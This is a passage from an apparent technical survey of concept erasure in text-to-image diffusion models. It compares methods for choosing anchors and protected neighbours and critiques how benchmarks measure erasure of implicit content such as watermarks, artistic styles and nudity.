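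The certainty levels mix up relevance and confidence. Thoroughbreds and Arabian horses, both among the held-back expressions, are rated "low" although they are certainly horses, and sheep, which are not horses, are rated "very low". The language model was instructed to order the entries by "relevance or confidence", and it seems to have used relevance. Less typical members therefore get less weight, but they should probably get more, since Saha and colleagues found that the subtypes farthest from the name survive most often.

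The next table shows how often, in percent, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL recognised what each prompt referred to. ESD-x had no lists, so for that method the two middle columns differ only in which expressions they contain.

| Targets and model | Target's name | Listed expressions | Held-back expressions | Held-back neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, unedited | 83.3 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
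| Objects, ESD-x | 3.3 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 69.9 |
| Objects, CRCE | 1.3 | 12.8 | 26.3 | 79.6 |
| Characters, unedited | 88.3 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 86.8 |
| Characters, ESD-x | 3.3 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 71.2 |
| Characters, CRCE | 0.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 80.3 |
| Celebrities, unedited | 90.9 | 17.1 | 17.9 | 93.2 |
| Celebrities, ESD-x | 1.8 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 68.4 |
| Celebrities, CRCE | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 87.0 |

The list of concepts to keep works well, and it also protects unlisted neighbours. The list of expressions to erase is less reliable. For objects, CRCE improves on ESD-x by 25 points for listed expressions but by only 14 for unlisted ones. For characters, it makes no real difference to unlisted expressions (7.7% and 7.5%). It does much better on celebrities, perhaps because their test descriptions resemble the listed ones. For example, Tom Cruise's training list includes "Maverick the pilot", and one of his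 test descriptions is "Top Gun pilot actor".

For objects, MACE left only 9.1% of the held-back expressions, far fewer than CRCE, but it also kept fewer neighbours (68.8%), so CRCE's advantage is mainly in what it preserves. Some of the other comparisons look unreliable. For example, UCE kept only 15% of the held-back neighbours here but 83% of the siblings in EraseBench.

Even the 26.3% for objects may be optimistic, because it was the lowest rate on the held-back expressions among the 16 combinations of $M$ and $N$ that Xue and colleagues tried. It came from $M = 5$ and $N = 3$, and the next lowest rate was 31.4%. Setting every certainty to 1 raised the rate from 26.3% to 36.0%.

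In the same experiment, the four runs with $M$ equal to $N$ left between 48% and 56% of the held-back expressions, while every other run left between 26% and 38%. The paper attributes the poor result for ten and ten to too many conflicting signals, but ten and five gave 33% and five and ten gave 31%. A bug that only matters when the two lists are the same length seems more likely.

The language model also doesn't always follow its instructions. It is supposed to avoid describing one person through another, since "Frequent co-star with Bruce Willis" will produce Bruce Willis instead of Samuel L. Jackson. Yet its list for Tom Cruise includes "Nicole Kidman's Former Spouse". Because the Joker's list had a similar entry, "Gotham City antagonist", erasing him left the image model unable to draw Batman.

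### Where the name should lead

CRCE pushes the name away from its old meaning without choosing a new one. Many other methods redirect it to an anchor concept, and the choice of anchor affects how much else changes. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared seven anchors for each of five objects. (They call the anchor the "target concept", which is confusing, since most papers use that term for the thing to erase.)

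One of the objects was the English springer, a breed of spaniel. Its anchors were a synonym, two close relatives (including the Clumber spaniel), the general word "dog", two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. After each erasure, the researchers generated 500 images for each of 25 object classes and checked whether an image classifier ranked the right class in its top five.

The synonym did the least damage to other classes but also erased the least. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The general word still damaged related classes. Close relatives preserved the most in all five cases while still removing the target.

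A likely reason is that a linear edit shifts every other prompt's output by some fraction of the distance between the target's old output and the anchor's, so a closer anchor means a smaller shift for all of them. *CRCE* reports a CLIP distance from "dog" of 0.42 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dhole", an Asian wild dog. If the layer roughly preserves these distances, redirecting "dog" to "cat" disturbs other prompts a little more than half as much as redirecting it to "dhole".

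But distance doesn't separate good anchors from synonyms. "Pooch" is 0.41 from "dog", almost the same distance as "cat". If "dog" were redirected to "pooch", the model would still draw dogs, so whoever chooses the anchor has to know what the words mean.

Bui and colleagues try to automate the choice with a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). It trains the new model to minimise a loss while repeatedly searching for the anchor $a$ that makes the same loss as large as possible:

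$$\min_{\text{new}}\;\max_{a}\;\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(a)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(a) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(a)\|^2.$$

The first term is meant to rule out synonyms. Their predictions are so close to the target's that the term stays small. The second term is large for the concept that the edit is currently damaging most, which is usually a close relative of the target. Training then reduces that damage, so the anchor also serves as a protected neighbour.

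The search covers the 100 vocabulary entries most similar to the target, and the result depends heavily on the vocabulary. With the class names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier still had the erased object among its five best guesses for 6.5% of images. This rose to 58% with a list from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked for 100 objects that resemble the target but aren't it. For "church", the training picked "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine" from that list, though "chapel" appears elsewhere in the paper as a synonym for "church".

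A close anchor also preserves synonyms that should be erased. When the prompt used a synonym, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck", the classifier's top five guesses included the target for 38% of AGE's images and 18% of ESD's. The target was the top guess for 21% and 8.5%, respectively.

In the largest test, which erased 25 classes at once, AGE with the ImageNet vocabulary kept 88% of similar classes, such as the Chihuahua and the tractor, while ESD kept 61%. AGE also left 34% of the erased classes, compared with 22% for ESD. Much of AGE's advantage in preserving similar classes therefore comes with weaker erasure.

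Erasure also damaged classes that seem unrelated to the erased concept. The original model drew oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) less reliably than the other classes, and almost any erasure, even of "Taylor Swift", made it draw them worse.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also recommends siblings as anchors. It requires an anchor to share the target's parent category but lack the target's defining features. In tests on ten concepts, anchors that overlapped with the target erased it least, and distant anchors did the most damage. Siblings had the best combined score, but erasure beyond a set threshold doesn't raise that score, which favours moderate anchors.

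Their method asks a language model for siblings and checks them with two automatic measures. The best sibling becomes the anchor, and the other good ones become protected neighbours for whichever erasure method the developer uses. Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of anchor matters more for "dog" than for "corgi". The effect of erasing "dog" is spread over more cross-attention layers, and concepts with widely spread effects tended to respond less predictably to different anchors.

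### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues combine an anchor and protected neighbours in a single rotation. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ is orthogonal ($P^\top P = I$). The basic version chooses $P$ to minimise

$$\|PWC_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|^2,$$

where the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ are the embeddings of the targets, their anchors and the concepts to keep. These are the two sums from UCE with a restriction on how the weights may change.

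The restriction makes the solution short. Put the starting points side by side in $A = [WC_1, WC_0]$ and the desired results in $B = [WC_*, WC_0]$. Since $P$ doesn't change lengths,

$$\|PA - B\|^2 = \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(P^\top M), \qquad M = BA^\top,$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $P$, so the best $P$ is the one that makes this trace largest. A singular value decomposition writes $M$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. This gives

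$$\text{tr}(P^\top M) = \text{tr}(V^\top P^\top U\,\Sigma).$$

The product $V^\top P^\top U$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when that product is the identity matrix, which happens when $P = UV^\top$.

The protected concepts enter through $M$. Written out, it is

$$M = W\,(C_*C_1^\top + K_0 + C_nC_n^\top)\,W^\top.$$

$K_0$ is an average over the words of 30,000 ordinary captions, and the program computes it once and reuses it for every erasure. The columns of $C_n$ are the target's neighbours, and each one biases $P$ toward leaving that neighbour unchanged.

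To see the compromise in two dimensions, suppose the anchor's output lies 40 degrees to one side of the target's, a neighbour's lies 30 degrees to the other side, and all three have the same length. The target should turn by 40 degrees and the neighbour should not turn, but a rotation of the plane turns everything equally. With equal weights, the best rotation is 20 degrees, which moves the target halfway to its anchor and the neighbour by the same amount. If the neighbour has three times the target's weight, the rotation shrinks to about 10 degrees. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, so a rotation can turn some directions a lot and others hardly at all, but the conflict remains wherever a target and a neighbour share directions.

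With many targets, the requirements for the individual anchors also conflict, so the final version of OCE only steers the targets as a group away from directions outside the space the anchors span. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an erased name may then produce something between concepts instead of a clean picture of the anchor.

The experiments rotate only the key matrices. This changes how strongly each region of the image draws on the content that "cat" contributes through its value, but that content is still in the model.

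OCE works very well on names. Sun and colleagues erased each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the model with the prompt "a photo of the" followed by the class name. CLIP still recognised the erased class in an average of 0.78% of images for dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and 4.61% for the other five classes. It recognised the classes that should have stayed about as often as before.

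It does less well on the I2P prompts. On FLUX.1 dev, OCE lowered the unsafe rate only from 0.44 to 0.23, the same as ESD. (OCE changed ordinary images much less, with an FID of 26.3 against 55.4.)

The 0.8% and 0.23 figures come from different models, so the gap between them may not come only from the difference between naming a target and implying it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OCE lowered the I2P rate from 0.52 to 0.11, which leaves about a fifth of the unsafe images. That is far more than the 1% to 5% for named classes, so implied content is harder for OCE to erase even on the same model. On FLUX, about half of the unsafe images remain. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so the researchers had to edit other layers, which may have weakened the erasure. They show only example pictures for named targets on FLUX, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

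The choice of anchor mattered less here than in the tests by Bui and colleagues. For the first five CIFAR-10 classes, hand-picked related anchors, such as "dog" for "cat", left 4.6% of the targets, random anchors left 6.2%, and the empty prompt left 7.4%.

The neighbour term has a clearer effect. Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once in 4.3 seconds. Afterwards, 3.4% of the images still showed the erased person, and 94.4% of the images of 100 other celebrities were correct. With a third of the weight on the neighbour term, these figures were 1.8% and 89.6%. But the 100 other celebrities were the ones on the protected list, so this test doesn't show what happens to celebrities who aren't on it.

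"Geometry" refers to angles in OCE and to positions in the picture in Geom-Erasing, and the two methods also have different requirements. OCE needs a word that makes the model draw the target, while Geom-Erasing, in its full form, needs a detector that can locate the target in an image. Nudity meets both requirements, Van Gogh's style only the first, and watermarks only the second.

### Finding the neighbours automatically

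Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, take their neighbours from the titles of Wikipedia articles. Their method, NLCE, finds the titles with the most similar embeddings and drops those that are abstract or that few people look up. It then ranks the rest by how much they look like the target according to CLIP. For ten neighbours or so, it multiplies the key and value matrices by

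$$I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F,$$

where $P_F$ picks out the directions of the target's words and $P_N$ those of the neighbours. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, this roughly removes the target's component and puts back the part that the neighbours share. Two further steps find the regions of the image where traces of the target remain and blank them out.

Some of the neighbours on the lists are surprising. For the Bluetick, an American hunting dog, the method found the beagle and the basset hound, but also Huckleberry Hound (a cartoon character), *Dogrel* (an album) and Leaf Hound (a rock band). It also found "Hound", a category that includes the Bluetick. The neighbours of the alpine sea holly include *Flor de la Mar*, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, the highest point in Kansas.

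NLCE nevertheless does well. It removed every recognisable Bluetick and kept 76% of the other breeds, while ESD-x left 12% of the Blueticks and kept 67% of the other breeds. When NLCE erased ten breeds together, it left 27% of them and kept 92% of the others.

Oddly, erasing ten breeds does less damage than erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE first checks whether the prompt mentions one of them and applies the edit only if so. Most prompts for other breeds then run on the unedited model. The researchers also tried three values of $\gamma$, and the share of breeds kept was 91.90% each time, as expected if the edit never ran on those prompts. The 92% may therefore be due more to this check than to the list of neighbours.

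Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, also look for neighbours, but in order to erase them. They build a graph that links words in the text encoder's vocabulary if their embeddings are similar. A score spreads from the target over at most two links, and the eight highest-scoring words are grouped with the target. For "bear", these include "grizzly" and "panda". The program then deletes from the prompt any word too strongly associated with this group, and the unchanged model generates an image from the remaining words.

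After erasing Snoopy, GrOCE has an FID of exactly zero for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, which the paper presents as perfect preservation. This score follows from the design, because the model produces the same image as before if the program deletes nothing from a prompt. A harder test would use siblings close enough to end up in the target's group. In the CLIP measurements above, "cat" is among the expressions closest to "dog", so erasing "dog" with GrOCE could well delete "cat" from prompts too.

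A fixed hierarchy, such as the one HGSS takes from WordNet, avoids that particular mistake, since it doesn't list cats under dogs.

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes the target with images as well as its name. Its method, Co-Erasing, steers the model away from both. The images can capture features that are hard to put into words, but they come from prompting the model with the target's name, so the method still depends on that name producing images of the target.

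### Content that no list covers

All these lists depend on someone being able to write down the words that lead to the target. This is realistic for horses and for some styles. A language model asked about Van Gogh would almost certainly mention *The Starry Night*, but Xue and colleagues leave testing styles to future work.

Listing a concept's terms is less realistic for violence or nudity, where a phrase such as "woman without clothes" contains no suspicious word. A longer list doesn't necessarily help, since TRCE gained nothing from using more than 20 terms. Prototypes learned from images need no list, but they bring in accidental associations.

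Listing members doesn't help with watermarks. If the word "watermark" doesn't control them, synonyms such as "copyright stamp", "stock photo logo" and "translucent lettering" probably don't either. The phrases that do produce watermarks, such as "news photo" and "vector art", describe pictures that users want. A developer who puts "news photo" on the list to erase loses the model's news photos, but putting it on the list to keep leaves the watermarks in place. Sun and colleagues list watermarks among the problems OCE hasn't solved.

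Images could help here, but not if they are generated from the concept's name alone. Most images generated from the prompt "watermark" would have no watermark, so someone would have to select watermarked images first, as Liu and colleagues did with a classifier when they trained new tokens for Geom-Erasing.

Gaps in a list are also hard to notice. In *CRCE*, one language model wrote all the expressions, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets. If the language model left out a phrase that leads to the target, the phrase is missing from both sets, and the erasure can score well even though the phrase still produces the target.

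## How tests of implicit erasure differ

Researchers usually test an erasure by giving the edited model a prompt such as "a photo of a French horn" and having a classifier check whether the image contains one. Papers on new methods have often used very few prompts. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, counted one prompt per concept for ESD and UCE, five for MACE and ten for AC, excluding unsafe content, which these papers tested with I2P. Wei and colleagues also object that the usual prompts are too simple and direct. The usual targets can be too easy as well. Fuchi and Takagi found that nearly every method could erase popular test objects such as tench (a fish), gas pumps and golf balls, but many failed on cats, dogs and frogs.

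A test of implicit erasure needs prompts that leave out the concept's name, a detector that looks for the content itself, and separate lists of neighbouring concepts that should be erased and those that should be kept. Adding more prompts or harder objects to a test that uses the name wouldn't reveal content that appears without it.

| Target | Prompts | Detector looks for | Should also go | Should stay |
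|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Captions of clean photographs | Any watermark | Imitation agency logos | Shop signs and other lettering in the scene |
| Van Gogh's style | "Starry night", descriptions of his paintings | The style | His less famous manners of painting | Monet's style |
| Vehicles | "Car", "bicycle", "boat" | The particular vehicle | All of these | Traffic lights |

The tester also has to run the same prompts on the unedited model. A model that can draw French horns will draw one almost every time someone asks, so a missing horn is good evidence of erasure. Implicit prompts produce the concept much less reliably. Fuchi and Takagi cite the prompt "model, an oil painting", which produces a nude about 13% of the time. A set of ten images from the unedited model would contain no nude about a quarter of the time ($0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$), so ten clean images after an erasure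 are weak evidence that it worked.

### How many images are enough

Suppose the true rates before and after erasure are $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each model has to generate about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

images. Geom-Erasing reduced watermarks from 11.1% to 7.3% in a model whose weights stayed the same. With these rates, the formula gives about 900 images per model. With only 100 per model, one would expect 11 watermarks before and 7 after, and the test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Showing that a second method gets from 7.3% down to 5% would take about 1,700 images each.

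By contrast, about ten images per model are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 30%, a typical drop when the prompt names an object. A sample that is large enough for named objects can therefore be far too small for watermarks.

The formula assumes that all images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to be similar. If each prompt gives $m$ images with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of images grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five images per prompt, as in EraseEval, and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 900 images become about 2,000. Generating one image each from more prompts would use the computing time better. Giving both models the same prompts and starting noise can also help, because some of the random variation cancels out.

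### When most detections are false alarms

More images don't correct a detector's errors. Take a detector that catches 90% of watermarked images (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of clean ones (its specificity). If 2% of the images really have a watermark, it reports

$$0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7\%.$$

Almost three quarters of those detections are false alarms. Even after a perfect erasure, the detector would report watermarks in 5% of images. Its errors have little effect on the measured rate when watermarks are common. If half the images had watermarks, it would report 47.5%.

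The true rate can be estimated by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This turns 6.7% back into 2%, but only if the specificity is 95%. If it were 97%, the true rate would be 4.3%, and if it were 94%, the true rate would be 0.8%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point would require running the detector on about 1,800 images that people had confirmed to be clean. Papers on erasure rarely report such a check, so it's often unclear whether the last few percent are a failure of the erasure or of the detector.

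### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues built the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) to test erasure with far more prompts than earlier work. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each concept, a language model listed 15 attributes, such as surroundings or clothing, and then wrote about 10,000 prompts that combine up to three of them. For example, one prompt puts Pikachu in a knight's armour.

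These prompts are varied, but most are explicit. Prompts for celebrities and characters contain the name, and the instructions for style prompts tell the language model to mention the artist. Only the unsafe prompts regularly omit the target's name. One violence prompt, for example, describes rival gangs fighting amid gunfire and broken glass.

The table shows results for seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first four columns give the percentage of images that still showed the target. The last column gives the percentage of images that correctly showed a concept close to the target, averaged over all four categories.

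| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Close concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| SLD | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 50.2 |
| AC | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 13.1 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
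| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 | 30.6 |

Every method removes most of the celebrities, but none gets unsafe content below 27%, and UCE hardly reduces it. Moon and colleagues suspect the reason is the wide range of words connected with unsafe content. That fits the results for implicit prompts elsewhere, but the columns differ in how the images were checked as well as in whether the prompt contains the name. A face-recognition program checked the celebrity images, while Q16 checked the unsafe ones without identifying what was unsafe in them. A picture with blood but no nudity could therefore count as a failure to erase nudity.

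For styles and characters, a vision-language model compared each new image with three from the unedited model. Moon and colleagues report its accuracy as about 83%, but their appendix shows that this figure is its sensitivity. Its false-alarm rate was 4.7% for styles and 1.5% for characters. Receler's 3.8% for styles is below that rate, so Receler may have removed the styles completely. UCE's 36.3% corresponds to a true rate of about 41%. These corrections are rough because the researchers checked the detector on whole art movements, such as Impressionism, while the targets are individual artists.

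One test for over-erasure generates ten images for each of the 100 WordNet words that CLIP places closest to the target. Erasing Pikachu also affected bananas, presumably because both are yellow. The unedited model produced a banana in eight of ten images, compared with six after UCE, two after ESD and one after Receler. The drop from eight to six could easily be chance, but the drop from eight to one is too large for that.

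HUB counts every close word as something the model should keep. That is right when the erased concept is "banana", but the words closest to "nudity" probably include "nakedness", which should also be erased. After ESD erased unsafe content, the model scored only 12.4% on keeping close concepts, compared with 60.9% for the unedited model, and part of that drop may be correct erasure. SEE and EraseBench avoid this problem by testing the neighbours that should be erased separately from those that should be kept.

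Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. After erasure with AC, 2.2% of the celebrities remained when the prompts were in English, but 12.8% remained when they were in the other languages, although "Brad Pitt" is spelled the same in all of them. Since a name's embedding depends on the words around it, an edit that works in an English sentence may work less well in a Spanish one.

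The translations also show why the rate before erasure matters. MACE left unsafe content in 34.4% of images from English prompts and 35.4% from translated ones, which looks like the same performance. But the unedited model's rate was 64.7% in English and only 32.2% in translation. MACE had therefore removed almost half of the unsafe content in English and none of it in translation. (Some of those detections may be errors, since MACE's images after this erasure matched their prompts very poorly.)

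Moon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to I2P. Q16 flagged only 33.9% of the images the unedited model generated from I2P prompts, about half the rate for the unsafe prompts in their own benchmark, HUB. A higher starting rate makes a reduction easier to detect, but I2P's prompts come from real users, while HUB's come from a language model instructed to write unsafe ones.

No method does best on every measure. Receler removes the most of the target concept but ranks last at drawing the other things a prompt asks for. UCE and AC do much less damage but leave more of the target. Selective Amnesia has the worst image quality of the seven methods and takes more than 476 GPU-hours per concept, compared with a few seconds for UCE.

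### What a single score can hide

Moon and colleagues also rank the methods on nine measures and average the ranks. UCE comes first with an average of 2.8, although it ranks sixth of seven at removing the target. Only three of the nine measures concern removal (in English, in translation and against prompts designed to defeat the erasure). The other six concern image quality, other content and efficiency. If removal counted for half of the total, Receler would come first with 2.75 and UCE second with 3.5.

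Liu and colleagues multiply the FID by the Implicit Concept Ratio (ICR), the share of images with the unwanted content, and divide by 100. A lower product is better. A given percentage change in either number counts equally, so a method that halves the watermarks and doubles the FID gets the same score as doing nothing. A model that drew only grey squares would score zero, the best possible result. For the model fine-tuned on QR codes, ESD reduces the product from 49.1 to 16.1 while the FID rises by 38%. Judged by the product alone, ESD would look very successful, even though the pictures have become much worse.

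The product also counts some of the benefit twice, because removing watermarks tends to improve the FID as well as the ICR. In the model with frozen weights, Geom-Erasing reduces the product by 39%, mostly by lowering the ICR. The FID also falls by 8%, and the product doesn't show how much of that comes from better pictures and how much from the missing watermarks.

EraseEval combines its scores with a geometric mean, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. A method that leaves the target in every image therefore gets the same overall score as one that erases the target by ruining the model.

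When no measure is close to zero, the geometric mean can be too lenient. On artists' styles, UCE scores 0.962 for prompts with the name, 0.333 for prompts without it, and 0.999 and 0.984 on the two measures of general damage. Its overall score is 0.749, which seems high for a method that usually fails when the prompt omits the name. Without the two general measures, it would be 0.566. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that those two measures hardly distinguish between methods, yet they are two of the four measures in the score. Because the score is the fourth root of the measures' product, halving the result for implicit prompts lowers it by only 16%.

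A combined score helps users choose a method quickly, but the best method depends on what they need. Someone removing watermarks from stock photographs may accept a few more watermarks in return for better pictures, while someone removing sexual images of a real person probably won't accept a similar tradeoff.

### Avoiding content and losing the ability to make it

Even a large test with a good detector measures only what the model produces from the test's prompts. A model that doesn't draw Van Gogh's style in the test may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but not use it for those prompts.

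In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance changes how the prompt steers the image, so the name produces something else, but the model can still generate the content. Removal makes the model unlikely to generate the content, however it is steered.

One study compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. With ordinary prompts that named the target, a classifier recognised it in at most 4.4% of images for every method, so all seven would have passed the usual test. The researchers then used several kinds of probe to look for remaining traces. UCE and ESD-x, the version of ESD tied to the word, left much of the content in the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at producing the target, and STEREO left far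 less in most of the tests. Some methods did well on one kind of probe and badly on another, so passing a single test isn't good evidence of removal.

The images that replace the target also give a clue. If the prompt still steers toward a church but the edit has removed the ability to make one, the model should settle on something close to a church. If the edit has weakened the steering, the replacements should vary, much like images from an empty prompt. When Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened the edits, gradient ascent tended to settle on one replacement, while both versions of ESD gave more varied ones. The researchers note that this test can mislead because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE, for example, could send every "church" prompt to the same anchor.

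Removal also made the models worse at drawing unrelated concepts. The edited models drew these correctly in 75.0% of images with UCE and 71.3% with ESD-x, but in only 52.2% with gradient ascent and 52.8% with STEREO. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

Avoidance would explain why "starry night" can still bring back Van Gogh's style after an edit to his name. But good results on implicit prompts don't prove that a concept was removed, because an edit could redirect the descriptions as well as the name. Geom-Erasing with frozen weights is designed to avoid concepts, yet it reduces watermarks in images whose prompts don't mention them.

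Whether avoidance is enough depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may only need its customers' pictures to be free of watermarks. Once the weights are public, content that the model merely avoids may come back. Lu and colleagues also didn't test the distinction on the hardest cases, which are abstract concepts such as violence and content like watermarks that the name doesn't control in the first place.

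### What eval-unlearn measures

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library, called eval-learn in its documentation, that runs 12 erasure methods through the same tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the latest version of each method as of September 2026. The nine measures cover how much of the target remains, how well the erasure resists prompts designed to defeat it, image quality, and how well the model keeps other concepts.

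Mansi and colleagues' evaluation only partly covers unnamed content. Their main measure of erasure is the share of images generated from I2P prompts that a detector flags as unsafe, and I2P mixes explicit and implicit prompts. They leave coverage beyond nudity and violence to future work.

The public results, on eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, are for nudity. The leaderboard combines safety $S$ and quality $Q$ into $\alpha S + (1-\alpha)Q$, once with $\alpha = 0.6$ and once with $\alpha = 0.4$, and ranks the methods by the average of the two scores. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers produced no unsafe images in any of the three erasure tests, but they rank 9th, 11th and 12th of 12 because they badly damaged the pictures. These low ranks seem fair, and eval-learn's *Concepts* warns against judging erasure without checking what the model has kept.

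Solving the two published scores for the safety part, $S$, gives 0.75 for Concept Steerers, which had no recorded failures, and 0.77 for MACE, which failed in two of the three tests. $S$ must therefore depend on something besides those failure rates.

The tests also appear to be small. All the I2P rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 images per method, although eval-learn's *ASR I2P* gives a default limit of 500 prompts. With 50 images, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the first two methods on the leaderboard would differ by two images. The leaderboard has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much nudity these prompts produced before erasure.

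The eval-learn library can test other implicit content if the user supplies the prompts. Its *UA-IRA* describes a measure that takes one file of prompts for the target and another for related concepts that should stay. The first file could contain "a painting of starry night", or "car" and "bicycle" for an erased "vehicle". The score is the average of the share of images from the first file's prompts that lack the target and the share from the second file's prompts that correctly show the related concepts.

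This score can be misleading for implicit prompts because it doesn't account for how often the unedited model produces the target. When Wei and colleagues used short descriptions of artists' styles, the unedited model produced the target style in only 18.6% of images and drew similar styles correctly in 68.7%, so it would score (0.814 + 0.687)/2 = 0.75. MACE would score 0.73 and ESD 0.57, both lower than the unedited model, even though both reduced the target. With prompts that name the artist, the unedited model would score only 0.50, MACE 0.77 and ESD 0.59. Anyone who uses this score to test descriptions should therefore also run the unedited model and compare the two shares separately.
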